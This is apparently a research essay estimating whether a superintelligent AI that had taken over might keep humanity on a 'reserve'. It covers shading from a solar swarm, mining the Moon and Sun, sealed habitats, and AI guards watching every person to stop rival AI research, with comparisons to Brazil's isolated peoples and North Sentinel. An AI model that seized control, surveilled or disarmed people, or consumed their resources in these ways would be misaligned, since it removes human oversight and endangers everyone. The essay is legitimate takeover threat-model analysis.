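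Harvests would suffer well before that. After the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, particles in the upper atmosphere cooled the world by about half a degree on average. The following year, summer frosts killed crops in New England, and cold, wet weather ruined harvests across much of western Europe. According to the table, a lasting loss of about 0.3 percent of sunlight would cool the world by the same amount. Farmers could adapt better to a steady change than to a sudden one, but crops already short of light would also grow less.

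An AI that wanted to leave the climate alone would therefore have to keep Earth's sunlight within about 0.1 percent of normal. If the swarm's gap were at Mercury's distance, stray collectors and debris in it could cover at most an area slightly larger than Earth's whole surface (calculated here). The limit on heat is stricter. To add no more than 0.1 percent to the energy Earth absorbs, a complete swarm would have to keep away more than 99.9 percent of the heat the planet would receive if the swarm radiated evenly.

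It would also have to do this for as long as the reserve lasted. Drescher notes that collectors fail and drift, so a swarm that began with a clear gap would gradually shade Earth without maintenance. If 3 percent of the collectors in a single complete layer stayed facing the Sun instead of turning aside, Earth could lose 3 percent of its light, enough for an ice age. Wright expects complete swarms to be several collectors deep, in which case a smaller proportion of failures would do the same damage.

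## Mining the Moon, the planets or the Sun, and living in enclosed habitats

An AI that kept Earth's sunlight and temperature steady could still harm the planet by taking apart the Moon or other planets. The tides, the seasons and the slow cycles of the climate depend partly on their gravity. The main early danger would be falling debris. Most of the other harm would take millions of years to appear, so it matters only for a reserve that lasts that long.

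### The Moon

Taking the Moon apart would need only about as much energy as the Sun puts out in five minutes (calculated here). The tides would change first. The Sun's tides are a little under half as high as the Moon's, so the highest tides would fall by about two-thirds. Mudflats and rocky shores would shrink, and the deep ocean would lose part of the energy that stirs it. *Habitable Zones in the Universe*, a survey of what makes planets liveable, notes that tides also mix minerals from the land into the sea. These changes would happen as fast as the AI removed the Moon.

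The Moon also steadies the tilt of Earth's axis, which causes the seasons. The tilt varies between 21.5 and 24.5 degrees in a cycle of about 41,000 years (Horner, Vervoort and colleagues, 2019, *Quantifying the Influence of Jupiter on the Earth's Orbital Cycles*). Even that small change makes ice caps grow and shrink.

Without the Moon, the tilt of Earth's axis would vary much more. The Sun and Moon pull on Earth's equatorial bulge, which makes the axis trace a slow circle, like a spinning top's, about once every 26,000 years. With only the Sun pulling, each circle would take about 68,000 years, based on figures in Li and Batygin's *On the Spin-axis Dynamics of a Moonless Earth* (2014). The other planets also rock the plane of Earth's orbit, and two of the main cycles in that motion take about 69,000 and 73,000 years (periods calculated here). When the axis circles at nearly the same rate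 as the orbit rocks, small pushes add up and the tilt changes unpredictably.

Li and Batygin estimate that without the Moon, Earth's tilt would take about 7.5 million years to wander between 0 and 45 degrees. Getting from 45 to 65 degrees would take about 2 billion years, because the pushes there are much weaker. At 45 degrees, Minneapolis would have the Sun overhead at midsummer and no sunrise at midwinter. They conclude that the changes would be slow enough for Earth to stay habitable. Their model simplifies the motion of the other planets but agrees with detailed simulations in which a moonless Earth's tilt stayed within a limited range for 2 billion years.

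An AI could turn the Moon into machinery without changing Earth's tides or destabilizing its axis if it kept all the mass in the same orbit, because the gravitational pull on Earth would be the same. An AI that spared Earth would also give up little more material by sparing the Moon, which has only about 1 percent of Earth's mass.

### Mercury, Mars and Jupiter

Removing Mercury, the planet that Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would use up, might even make Earth slightly safer, because Mercury's orbit is the most likely to destabilize the inner planets. *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012) describes 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years. In one, Mercury's orbit became more elongated, and then the orbits of all the inner planets became unstable. In some slightly altered versions of that run, Earth collided with Venus, Mars or Mercury.

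Zeebe (2015) ran 1,600 simulations for *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit*, using a more accurate method for close encounters. Mercury hit Venus or the Sun in ten of them, but no planet came close to hitting Earth. Once Mercury was gone, the remaining planets' orbits were very stable. These simulations only partly test the effect of mining Mercury, because in seven of the ten cases its mass ended up in Venus instead of in a swarm.

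Mars affects Earth more subtly. According to *The Dependence of Earth Milankovitch Cycles on Martian Mass* (2025), a 2.4-million-year cycle in the shape of Earth's orbit disappears in simulations as the mass of Mars approaches zero. Losing this cycle would alter the long-term pattern of Earth's climate, but nobody alive at the time would notice.

Jupiter has a larger effect on Earth's orbit. Horner, Vervoort and colleagues ran 159,201 simulations with Jupiter on different orbits, and Earth's actual climate cycles fell in the middle of the simulated range. Earth's cycles could therefore become larger or smaller if Jupiter moved. The researchers didn't test what would happen if Jupiter disappeared.

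The evidence is mixed for the common belief that Jupiter shields Earth from asteroids and comets. Horner and Jones (2012), in *Quantifying Jupiter's influence on the Earth's impact flux*, simulated 100,000 asteroids over 10 million years with Jupiter at 12 different masses. To get enough collisions to count, they gave Earth a radius of a million kilometres.

Asteroids would hit Earth about 3.5 times less often if Jupiter had 1 percent of its real mass, but almost twice as often if it had 10 to 25 percent, because a planet of that size disturbs more of the asteroid belt. Comets with short orbits also hit most often in that range. Horner and Jones found about as many of these comet impacts with almost no Jupiter as with the real one, while *Solar System Physics for Exoplanet Research* (2020) gives less than a quarter as many. Jupiter does protect Earth from comets from the far edge of the solar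 system. Horner, Jones and Chambers (2009), in *Jupiter*, found that these hit most often when there was no giant planet.

If an AI took Jupiter apart, the planet's mass would therefore pass through the most dangerous range. But an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth only about once in 100 million years, and doubling that rate for a few thousand years would add very little risk. An AI able to dismantle Jupiter could also push dangerous asteroids aside.

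### Falling debris

Mining waste could do harm within years. If an AI dismantled the Moon carelessly and a millionth of it fell to Earth in one year, the impacts would release about 290 watts per square metre, more than the 239 that Earth absorbs from the Sun. To keep this heat below 0.1 percent of absorbed sunlight, the AI would have to keep the amount that falls each year below about a billionth of the Moon (calculated here).

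Dust would probably set a stricter limit. A billionth of the Moon is more than 70 billion tonnes, about a thousand times the weight of the sulphur dioxide that Tambora put into the air in 1815. Rock dust falls out of the air faster than volcanic haze and blocks sunlight differently, so the comparison is rough, but a thousandfold difference is still worrying.

Debris from Mercury would be less dangerous to Earth because most of it would stay nearer the Sun, though sunlight would push the finest grains outwards past Earth's orbit. In *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, Harry (2026) warns that collisions within a swarm could produce fragments that cause further collisions, and suspects that nobody could maintain a large swarm for very long periods.

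### Taking matter from the Sun

Star lifting means removing matter from a star. In the usual design, a swarm of collectors focuses sunlight on a small patch of the Sun until the gas there moves fast enough to escape. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, credit the engineer David Criswell with popularizing the idea in 1985 as a way to make a star last longer.

An AI might have two reasons to mine the Sun. The first is to save fuel. The Sun will fuse only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells into a red giant, and any light the AI doesn't use escapes for good, while stored hydrogen would remain available. The second is to use the matter itself, since the Sun holds more than 99 percent of the mass in the solar system. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a computer's maximum possible speed depends on its total energy, most of which is in its mass. Nobody knows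 how to build computers near that limit, but an AI that could would value a kilogram of the Sun far more than the sunlight that kilogram would eventually produce.

Dismantling the Sun would take as much energy as it now emits in about 30 million years, on top of the heat it already holds. The AI could go faster by fusing some of the hydrogen it removed, since each kilogram would release enough energy to lift about 3,300 more from the Sun's surface. Getting rid of the waste heat would be harder. To finish in 10,000 years, the AI would have to use nearly 3,000 times the Sun's present power. If 1 percent of that escaped as heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive almost 30 times as much power as it does now (all figures calculated here).

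An AI that could reach other stars might mine those instead and lose only the time it took to get there. This choice would be easy for a patient AI with some concern for people but hard for an AI in a race, because the Sun is the only large store of matter within four light years.

### A slower version that could help Earth

Slow star lifting could keep Earth habitable for longer. The Sun is gradually growing brighter, and in about a billion years it will be too bright for life on Earth's surface. Scoggins and Kipping calculate that removing about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms from the Sun each year, a fiftieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, would hold Earth's sunlight constant. The Sun would then burn hydrogen steadily for 16 to 20 billion years in total instead of 10 billion. Depending on the method, removing the mass would use between 0.03 and 3 percent of the Sun's energy output.

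Harry simulated the Sun's interior with a faster rate of removal, 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, and got a much smaller benefit. The steady phase ended 5.1 billion years from now instead of 4.7 billion. The results probably differ in part because Scoggins and Kipping treat the lifted Sun as a naturally smaller star, although they acknowledge that removing gas from the surface leaves behind the helium that has built up in the core.

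Harry also finds that Earth would stay in the "habitable zone", where a planet could have liquid water, for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. But by the end of the Sun's steady phase, Earth would get only about two-thirds of its present sunlight (calculated here from his figures). That would freeze the oceans unless the air held far more greenhouse gas.

The speed at which an AI removed the Sun's mass would therefore matter. Scoggins and Kipping show that the sunlight reaching Earth varies with LM², where L is the Sun's brightness and M its mass, because Earth's orbit widens as the Sun gets lighter. If brightness varies with the fourth power of mass, removing 1 percent of the Sun would eventually cut Earth's sunlight by about 6 percent (calculated here), close to the point where the oceans might freeze over. At their rate, removing that much would take a billion years, and the Sun's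 natural brightening over that time would make up for the loss. An AI that did it in a thousand years would have to replace the lost light some other way.

### What Earth would need without the Sun

If an AI used up the Sun, Earth would need a new source of light and heat. Harry proposes fusion reactors floating in Jupiter's atmosphere that would beam power to lasers. The lasers would send light matching the Sun's to a reflector about 10 kilometres wide, which would circle Earth once a day to give people normal days and nights. He calculates that the giant planets hold enough hydrogen and helium to do this for about 9 million billion years.

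The reactors would have to supply 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, which would take about 1,300 kilograms of fuel a second (calculated here). That is a trivial amount for an AI mining a star, but the AI would have to leave part of a giant planet for people and keep the machinery running.

Earth's orbit would depend on where the Sun's matter went. If the AI spread it evenly within Earth's orbit, that orbit would stay the same, because a ball of matter exerts the same gravity on objects outside it however tightly it is packed. If the AI slowly sent half the Sun's mass out of the solar system, Earth would end up twice as far out, with a year four times as long (calculated here). If it sent all the mass away, Earth would drift off into space, which people could survive as long as the artificial sun went with it.

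An AI could also move Earth, for instance closer to a Sun it had dimmed. *Astronomical engineering* describes how to move Earth outwards to escape a brightening Sun. A large asteroid or comet would pass close to Earth about once every 6,000 years, pull it slightly outwards, then pick up new energy from Jupiter. A mistake in aim could wipe out nearly all life. Harry prefers a continuous beam of oxygen from Jupiter, which would push Earth to 1.2 times its present distance from the Sun over 100 million years. Both methods are far too slow for an AI that meant to use up the Sun within a few thousand years.

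The remaining option is to move the people. Harry estimates that sending 10 billion people to another star at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10³¹ joules, enough to run the artificial sun for nearly 2 million years (calculated here). He thinks that staying on Earth would be easier than living in space habitats, and that both would be easier than leaving for another star. But he is writing about a civilization that looks after itself and is attached to its home. An AI that wanted Earth's rock might choose to move people off the planet instead.

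The astrophysicist Avi Loeb, in Scientific American's *What Will We Do When the Sun Gets Too Hot*, favours a giant habitat that could move towards or away from the Sun. He concedes that it might not be as beautiful as Earth but expects people to adapt, as their ancestors did in going from the savannah to small apartments in Manhattan. Harry cites a design for rotating cylinders with a radius of 461 kilometres, which could provide 50 times Earth's land area if builders used all the carbon in the asteroid belt.

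### Biosphere 2

The best-known attempt to seal people inside a working ecosystem is Biosphere 2, a glass and steel building in Arizona that covers about 1.27 hectares. It contained a small rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a marsh, an ocean with a coral reef and a farm of about a fifth of a hectare. Eight people entered in September 1991 and stayed for two years, trying to live on what grew inside. The building exchanged almost no air with the outside, but it drew electricity and cooling from a power plant next door.

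Over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from 20.9 percent of the air to about 14.5 percent, roughly what people breathe at an altitude of 4,000 metres. The crew grew tired and had trouble sleeping, and in January 1993 the managers began pumping in oxygen. Researchers from Columbia University found that microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned the carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the building's bare concrete absorbed much of it first.

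The crew of Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, grew about four-fifths of their food. They were hungry much of the time, and most lost a good deal of weight. The glass and its frame blocked about half the sunlight, and unusually cloudy winters cut it further. Nineteen of the 25 vertebrate species that the designers had put inside died out, as did all the pollinating insects, while ants and cockroaches multiplied. The ecologists Joel Cohen and David Tilman concluded in 1996 that nobody yet knew how to build a system that would do for people what natural ecosystems do.

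Biosphere 2 was one experiment with eight people, and some of its problems were easy to fix. Workers sealed the concrete before a second crew moved in for six months in 1994. An AI could also avoid much of the difficulty by using machines for the work that soil and plants did in Biosphere 2. The International Space Station has had people aboard continuously since 2000, with equipment that splits water to make oxygen and recovers most of the water the crew uses, though its food still comes from Earth. Together, the two projects suggest that people are much easier to keep alive in a sealed habitat than a rainforest is.

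### Feeding people by lamplight

A habitat far from the Sun, underground or beneath a finished swarm would have to grow its food under lamps. That would take far more than the 800 gigawatts in the food itself, because energy is lost at each step. The power a person needs is

P = 100 W ÷ (lamp efficiency × crop efficiency × edible share).

Good LED greenhouse lamps turn about 60 percent of their electricity into light that plants can use. The best evidence on how efficiently crops use that light comes from wheat that the plant scientists Bruce Bugbee and Frank Salisbury grew indoors in the 1980s, with extra carbon dioxide and as much water and fertilizer as it could use. In dim light, the wheat stored just over 10 percent of the usable light's energy in plant matter, and about 41 percent of that matter was grain. In very bright light, it stored 7 percent, and 44 percent of the matter was grain.

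Dim light therefore requires 100 ÷ (0.6 × 0.10 × 0.41), or about 4.1 kilowatts a person, and bright light about 5.4. For 8 billion people, that is 33 to 43 terawatts, around twice the world's present energy use. The bright fields would take up about 9 square metres a person, roughly the area of Ireland in total, and the dim ones about 44, roughly the area of Germany (all calculated here). The habitat would also have to get rid of the heat, which in space would take about 5 square metres of radiator a person.

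These figures are close to the lowest for ordinary crops because they assume people eat only wheat, which nobody would want to do. If a quarter of people's calories came from animals that turned a tenth of their feed into food, the power needed would more than triple. An AI that cared only about keeping people alive could use less power by feeding them bacteria grown with hydrogen, which some companies already sell as protein. If that process turned a fifth of its electricity into food, it would need about 500 watts a person (calculated here).

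The table compares these amounts with the power needed to light crops or the whole planet with lamps or an artificial sun (calculated here, with 40 terawatts for the habitat).

| What the AI supplies | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy alone | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Lamps for wheat in habitats | 4 × 10¹³ | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Lamps for all of today's cropland | about 5 × 10¹⁵ | about 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
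| Light for the whole Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Lighting the whole Earth would take more than 4,000 times as much power as feeding everyone in habitats. The difference in materials is even larger. Harry allows about 1,000 tonnes of structure for each person on a long voyage. At that rate, habitats for 8 billion people would have about a billionth of Earth's mass, or four millionths of the asteroid belt's (this report's calculation). An AI that moved everyone into habitats could use almost all of Earth's rock and metal.

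A billionth of the Sun's power is 10,000 times what the lamps in these habitats would need. An AI willing to give people that much might still not leave a gap in its swarm for sunlight to reach Earth.

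## What human life on a reserve would involve

An AI that kept people alive, whether on Earth or in sealed habitats, would also have to decide what to let them do, since they might try to build a rival superintelligence. In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He claims that killing people would be easier than watching them, partly because they would work to defeat the surveillance.

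Shulman replies in the comments that an AI could provide several superintelligent police for every person. They would be copies of systems the AI already used everywhere else, and they could also run the machinery that people depended on. He estimates that the police would use little energy compared with human bodies, and would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

### How much power the guards would need

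Suppose each person had ten AI guards, each using 1 kilowatt, roughly what a leading AI chip uses today. The table shows the total power for eight billion people, along with a lower-power case and a higher-power one (calculated here).

| Guards for each person | Total power | Share of Earth's sunlight | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, at 10 watts each | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 0.0005% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
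| Ten, at 1 kilowatt each | 8 × 10¹³ W | 0.05% | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| A thousand, at 1 kilowatt each | 8 × 10¹⁵ W | 5% | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Shulman's comparison with human bodies would be right only if ten guards ran on about 10 watts each, half of what a human brain uses. At a kilowatt each, they would together use a hundred times as much power as the person they guarded. His main point still holds, because even a thousand guards per person would use far less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

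Ten guards per person, at a kilowatt each, would use a little over four times as much power as the world does now. Releasing that heat on Earth would warm the planet by only about 0.1 °C, including climate feedbacks. But if heat release were limited to 0.1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, the guards would use up two-thirds of that allowance, leaving less for people's own energy use (calculated here). The AI could avoid this by putting most of the computing in orbit and leaving only cameras and robots on the ground. A signal would take less than a hundredth of a second to reach a satellite 1,000 kilometres up and return.

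The AI couldn't run so many guards at first. The 50 gigawatts that the world's data centres used in 2024 would run only 50 million guards, or one for every 160 people (calculated here). The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about one full-time employee for every 180 people in 1989. AI guards wouldn't need sleep and could each follow many conversations at once, but the AI would also have other uses for those computers. Growing from 50 gigawatts to 80 trillion watts would take between ten and eleven doublings, or about eight to thirteen years at the rates Binder estimates for industry as a whole.

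Soares has a stronger case when he doubts that the guards would never make a mistake. Suppose an AI would give up at most a billionth of its resources to keep people alive. The total chance that people ever took everything from it would then have to stay below one in a billion. Spread over a million years, that is one in 10¹⁵ each year (calculated here), and people have never built a security system known to be that reliable. But the AI would have to protect itself from other AIs and from faulty copies of itself anyway, and people working in secret on home-made equipment would probably be much weaker opponents.

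One commenter thinks people could seriously threaten the AI only before it was fully dominant. A superintelligence would be far better than people at building its own successors, so its harder problem would be making sure those successors shared its goals. Another commenter replies that the AI could face both problems at once. The first seems right about the timing, because a rival that began on Earth could take much less once the AI had spread to other stars. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for the first years after a takeover, when the AI would also have the fewest guards.

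### What the guards would have to prevent

Building a rival AI takes computers, so a cautious AI would probably start by controlling those. Large data centres are easy to find because they give off a lot of heat, and only a few factories make advanced chips. Small machines would be harder to police. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so people might eventually learn to build a capable AI with equipment that fits in a cellar. To prevent that, the AI would have to take away nearly all computers or watch what people did with them.

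The AI would also have to watch for research, which people can do with pencil and paper. Universities could keep teaching most subjects while guards stopped work on AI and perhaps on some kinds of mathematics and chip design. Scientists might struggle to tell which research was forbidden, and the AI might not want to tell them, since an exact description of a dangerous idea could help people find it.

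An AI spread across the solar system could survive the loss of everything it had on Earth, so human weapons would matter less to it. It would still have reasons to disarm people, because nuclear weapons and engineered viruses could destroy its guards, help a revolt, or kill the people it was trying to keep alive. Many people would welcome this restriction, although it would leave them with no way to fight back.

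Space travel would pose a greater risk to the AI, because settlers could build things out of sight. A radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so guards would have to go with the settlers and act on their own. Fast ships could also be used as weapons. A 1,000-tonne ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would carry as much energy as about 100,000 megatons of TNT (calculated here). An AI with a swarm of thin solar collectors around the Sun would have good reason not to let anyone fly such a ship unsupervised.

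People would have very little privacy under any of these arrangements, because guards looking for secret research would need to know what people read, built and said to one another. People might rarely notice the guards. An AI could tell its guards to report only forbidden work and forget everything else, but nobody on the reserve could check whether they did.

The AI could watch people less closely if it left them with less technology. A commenter suggests that destroying human technology would be easier than killing everyone, because eight billion "cavemen" wouldn't build a rival superintelligence any time soon. The commenter adds that for most people this might be as bad as being killed, since they depend on global supply chains to survive. Once it had plenty of guards, the AI could give people more technology and watch how they used it.

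### Strict and generous reserves

A strict reserve would confine people and limit them to low technology. Soares thinks this is unlikely because he expects everyone to die. He grants that people might instead get a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo or, with luck, around a star of their own.

Shulman thinks it more likely that people would get a small share of the resources, without necessarily being confined or limited to low technology. He argues that the AI would give up little by not imposing either restriction.

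How bad a strict reserve would be depends on what level of technology the AI allowed. In 1800 the world had about a billion people, and roughly two in five children died before the age of five, compared with fewer than one in 25 today. About half of humanity now depends on food grown with synthetic fertilizer, so people limited to the technology of 1800 couldn't feed today's population without food from the AI.

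A technology limit set around 1950 would be much easier to live with. The United States then had antibiotics, tractors and electricity but no microchips, and its life expectancy was about 68 years, compared with about 79 now. People on the reserve would still know that microchips were possible, so guards would have to stop them from making any.

In a generous reserve, people would have plenty of energy and better medicine than anyone has today. Giving everyone 10 kilowatts, slightly more than the average American uses, would take 80 trillion watts, the same amount of power as ten guards for each person would use. The guards and the generous supply would together need less than half a trillionth of the Sun's output (calculated here), so an AI would save very little of the available energy by keeping people poor. If it kept them poor anyway, the reason would more likely be worry about security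 or a preference for people living simply.

Medicine would be harder to share safely than energy. A laboratory that can design a vaccine can also design a virus, and treatments that made people much more intelligent might make them more dangerous to the AI. A cautious AI might therefore hand out finished medicines without explaining how to make them. People would live longer but couldn't make the medicines themselves if the deliveries stopped.

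Even a generous AI might limit the human population. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, it would reach about 170 trillion in a thousand years, and the guards alone would need about ten times the sunlight that reaches Earth (calculated here). Birth rates are falling, so the limit might never matter, but treatments that stopped ageing would make it matter much sooner. The AI could also prevent people from having any descendants. One commenter who estimated how many people an AI would kill didn't count a case in which everyone lives a normal lifespan but civilization then ends.

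### Depending on the AI

People on a reserve would depend on the AI for as long as it controlled the space around them. It would have to keep sunlight reaching Earth and limit the heat and pollution from its industry. People could measure a change in sunlight or temperature from the ground but could not correct it.

People would have little time to bargain if they lost sunlight. The world typically has about 900 million tonnes of grain in storage at the end of a season, which would feed eight billion people for about six months if they shared it equally and fed none to animals (calculated here). Most people would therefore run out of food before the top of the ocean froze.

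Asteroids are a smaller danger, and people have begun learning to deflect them. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and measurably changed its orbit around a larger one. People on a reserve without rockets would have to rely on the AI to deflect asteroids and any debris from its mining.

People would also be unable to enforce the terms of the reserve. Human agreements usually last because breaking them has consequences, such as a lawsuit, a boycott or a war. The AI could give people a way to punish a broken promise, such as control of a few of its power stations, but it would have posted guards to keep them from getting anything that could hurt it badly enough to deter it.

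The AI's concern for people would therefore have to last as long as the reserve did, through every redesign of the AI's software and every change in its goals. A reserve covering the whole solar system would be less fragile, because the Sun would keep shining even if the AI lost interest. People there would still have to live with any guards the AI had left behind.

### How a reserve would begin

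Life on a reserve might begin amid the destruction left by a takeover, which Greenblatt expects to kill a large share of humanity on average. Survivors would have to find food, clean water and medicine in an economy that AIs might have been running for years, scheduling ships, balancing power grids and managing warehouses. These services could stop because the AI wanted the machines for something else, or because people had shut them down to try to stop it.

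The AI's security measures could do as much harm as the fighting. If it had few guards in the early years, its easiest precaution would be to cut off the internet and seize computers, which would also stop payments, deliveries and much hospital care. Around nine million people have type 1 diabetes, for example, and most of them would die within weeks without insulin.

An AI that wanted people to survive would have to very quickly replace what it had broken. Feeding eight billion people on grain alone would take nearly 5 million tonnes a day, or about 70 large shiploads (calculated here). That would be easy for an AI with a mature robot industry, but in the first months it might have few robots to spare. The delay that Christiano and Greenblatt worry about would include time for this work as well as for building the shelters or factories in space.

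### Brazil's isolated peoples

One commenter in the discussion with Soares expects young AIs to treat people, at least at first, as colonial powers treated indigenous societies, because the AIs will have learned from human writing. Brazil has tried both seeking out indigenous societies and leaving them alone.

For much of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials sent expeditions to contact isolated peoples, often to clear the way for roads and dams. *Isolated groups*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Indigenous Peoples in Brazil, reports that officials contacted the Panará in 1973 so that the government could build a highway. Of about 400 Panará, 87 survived, and officials later moved them to a park. The Waimiri Atroari fell from around 3,000 people to 500 after another highway project forced them into contact.

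Disease was the main killer when expeditions contacted isolated indigenous peoples in Brazil. Sydney Possuelo, who took part in contacting seven peoples, told the Pulitzer Center that the flu virus "was like a suicide bomber". According to *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?*, in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, half of a people commonly died in the first year after contact, even when expeditions brought doctors and medicine.

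In 1987 Possuelo organized a meeting of the government's contact specialists, who agreed that officials should contact a group only if it was in danger. Field teams now monitor isolated peoples from a distance, using the traces these peoples leave in the forest, and try to keep intruders out. By 2025 the government had 114 records of isolated groups in the Brazilian Amazon, of which it had confirmed 29.

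Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries. It says that these groups are generally healthy when outsiders leave them and their land alone, but warns that nearly half could disappear within ten years. Loggers threaten almost 65 percent of the groups and miners more than 40 percent. The warning comes from an organization that campaigns for indigenous rights, and nobody can examine the health of people who avoid all visitors. But the deaths that followed earlier contacts are well documented.

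Official protection of isolated peoples' land has often come slowly. In six cases from Brazil and Peru that Survival International lists, full recognition took between 18 and 41 years. Critics say governments neglect these peoples because they don't vote and other people want their land, according to PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade*. A change of government can also weaken protection, as happened in Brazil under President Jair Bolsonaro between 2019 and 2022.

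In November 2026 about 20 isolated Awá people approached a government post and a neighbouring village in Maranhão, Brazil, according to the Associated Press story *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (ABC News, 2026). The story cites Survival International's account that they asked for yams and took them back into the forest. Villagers told an indigenous organization that the children and old people looked very thin, according to Superinteressante's *O que sabemos sobre o contato de indígenas awás isolados na Amazônia*. Nobody has confirmed that they were malnourished or why they came, but local leaders suspect that loggers and illegal hunters have reduced their food supply.

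If the leaders are right, the Awá were going hungry on protected land because of people who had no particular interest in harming them. An AI's factories could harm people on a reserve in the same way, by polluting their air or using up their water. The comparison also suggests that a reserve would be safer under one AI than under several, because an AI that wanted to protect Earth might be unable to control its rivals, just as Brazil's government can't fully control the loggers.

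In 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* that contact with isolated peoples was inevitable and that governments should manage it for the peoples' protection. A 2017 post on the blog Ethnoground argued that the debate that followed presented a false choice between forced contact and total isolation. Márcio Santilli, a former head of Brazil's indigenous affairs agency, told *Scientific American* that leaving isolated peoples alone does only buy time, but that this time is essential for softening the effects of contact.

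An AI with a rule against interfering with others might also leave people alone. A commenter on Soares's essay thinks training on human culture could easily produce such a rule, which would protect whoever was already there even if the AI had no special fondness for humans. Isolated peoples in the Amazon can survive being left alone because they produce their own food. Most people depend on supply chains, so being left alone after those had collapsed would kill many of them.

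The comparison is weakest on disease, which did the most damage in Brazil. An AI wouldn't carry human infections, and it would know far more about human biology than Brazilian officials knew about the Panará's immunity.

### North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel, an island about 10 kilometres wide in India's Andaman chain, comes closer to a reserve with a guarded border. India's government estimates that 50 people live there. Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe*, an AFP story, describes a zone extending five kilometres out to sea that outsiders may not enter. Officials call the policy "eyes on, hands off".

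India leaves the Sentinelese about one part in 55,000 of its land (calculated here from the island's area of roughly 60 square kilometres), far more than the one-billionth share usually discussed for an AI. This example suggests that a powerful society can keep a small promise to people who have nothing to offer it, though partly because few others want the island.

For years the government sent missions with gifts such as coconuts. According to Survival International, it stopped only after the islanders had rejected many of the missions and campaigners had protested. The anthropologist Anstice Justin, who visited more than 30 times between 1986 and 2004, says outsiders still don't know what the islanders call themselves.

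The islanders also defend their border. In 2018 they killed an American missionary who had landed illegally. But their arrows keep outsiders away only because India's government chooses to respect the islanders' wishes. The police still catch poachers inside the zone, and in 2025 they arrested an American who had landed for five minutes.

Justin now thinks it may be time to renew contact, because the modern world won't leave the islanders alone. Survival International disagrees, since the Sentinelese have made clear that they don't want visitors. It points out that contact helped reduce the population of the Great Andamanese, a group of peoples on nearby islands, by as much as 99 percent.

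Help can also do damage. Manish Chandi, who has worked with communities on these islands for decades, says in Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026) that misinformed welfare policies are undermining their ability to support themselves. Similarly, if an AI supplied all the food, machines and medicine on a generous reserve, the people there could forget within a few generations how to produce their own.

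India has been less willing to leave a more valuable island alone. The government plans a port, a city and a military base on Great Nicobar, home to the mostly uncontacted Shompen. Hindustan Times' *Great Nicobar project* reports that Meena Gupta, a former senior official, has challenged the project's approvals in court. The Supreme Court refused to block her case, and its judges said India's constitution protects tribal culture. The government's lawyer called the project one of "utmost importance to the nation".

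The Shompen have a chance of keeping their land partly because some members of the more powerful society are arguing for them in its courts. People on a reserve would have this kind of help only if some of the AIs took their side and the others respected shared rules.

An AI would have more reason to watch eight billion people who had recently built a superintelligence than India has to watch the Sentinelese. India's police watch the sea around North Sentinel Island but have no reason to care what the islanders do in the forest, because 50 people with bows can't threaten India. An AI might care equally little about what a small population without computers did.

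### Strict nature reserves

The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which sets the standard categories for protected areas, calls places where managers tightly limit visits and use "strict nature reserves". Iceland has run the volcanic island of Surtsey this way since 1965 and lets almost nobody but scientists land. Despite these limits, a visitor once left seeds that grew into a tomato plant, which scientists removed.

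Pollution and development outside a reserve often do more harm than visitors. Researchers who trapped flying insects in 63 protected areas in Germany found that the weight of their catch fell by more than three-quarters between 1989 and 2016. They suspected that the farms around most of these areas were a cause. The ecologist William Newmark found that national parks in western North America had lost mammal species since their founding, with smaller parks losing more. A human reserve on one island or a few scattered zones would be harder to protect than the whole Earth.

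Leaving a reserve's inhabitants alone can also end in disaster. At the Oostvaardersplassen, a fenced reserve near Amsterdam, managers let cattle, horses and deer live with little help, although it isn't formally a strict reserve. The herds grew until food ran short, and in the winter of 2017–18 about 3,300 of some 5,200 animals died. Rangers shot most of them to spare them from starving. After public protests, the provincial government decided to manage the herds more actively. An AI with a policy of leaving people alone inside a closed border would have to choose between intervening and letting them starve if they outgrew their food supply.

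Unlike deer, people could help prevent this by planning their harvests, limiting their numbers and telling the AI what was going wrong. An AI would also understand its reserve far better than rangers understand theirs. But it would have to worry that people might build a rival, so it would have a stronger reason than any park manager to interfere in their lives.

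## Whether survival on a reserve would still be a catastrophe

People on a generous reserve might be healthier and better fed than anyone is today. Many researchers would still call the takeover that led to it an existential catastrophe, a category that also includes human extinction.

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent, since extinction also destroys humanity's potential.

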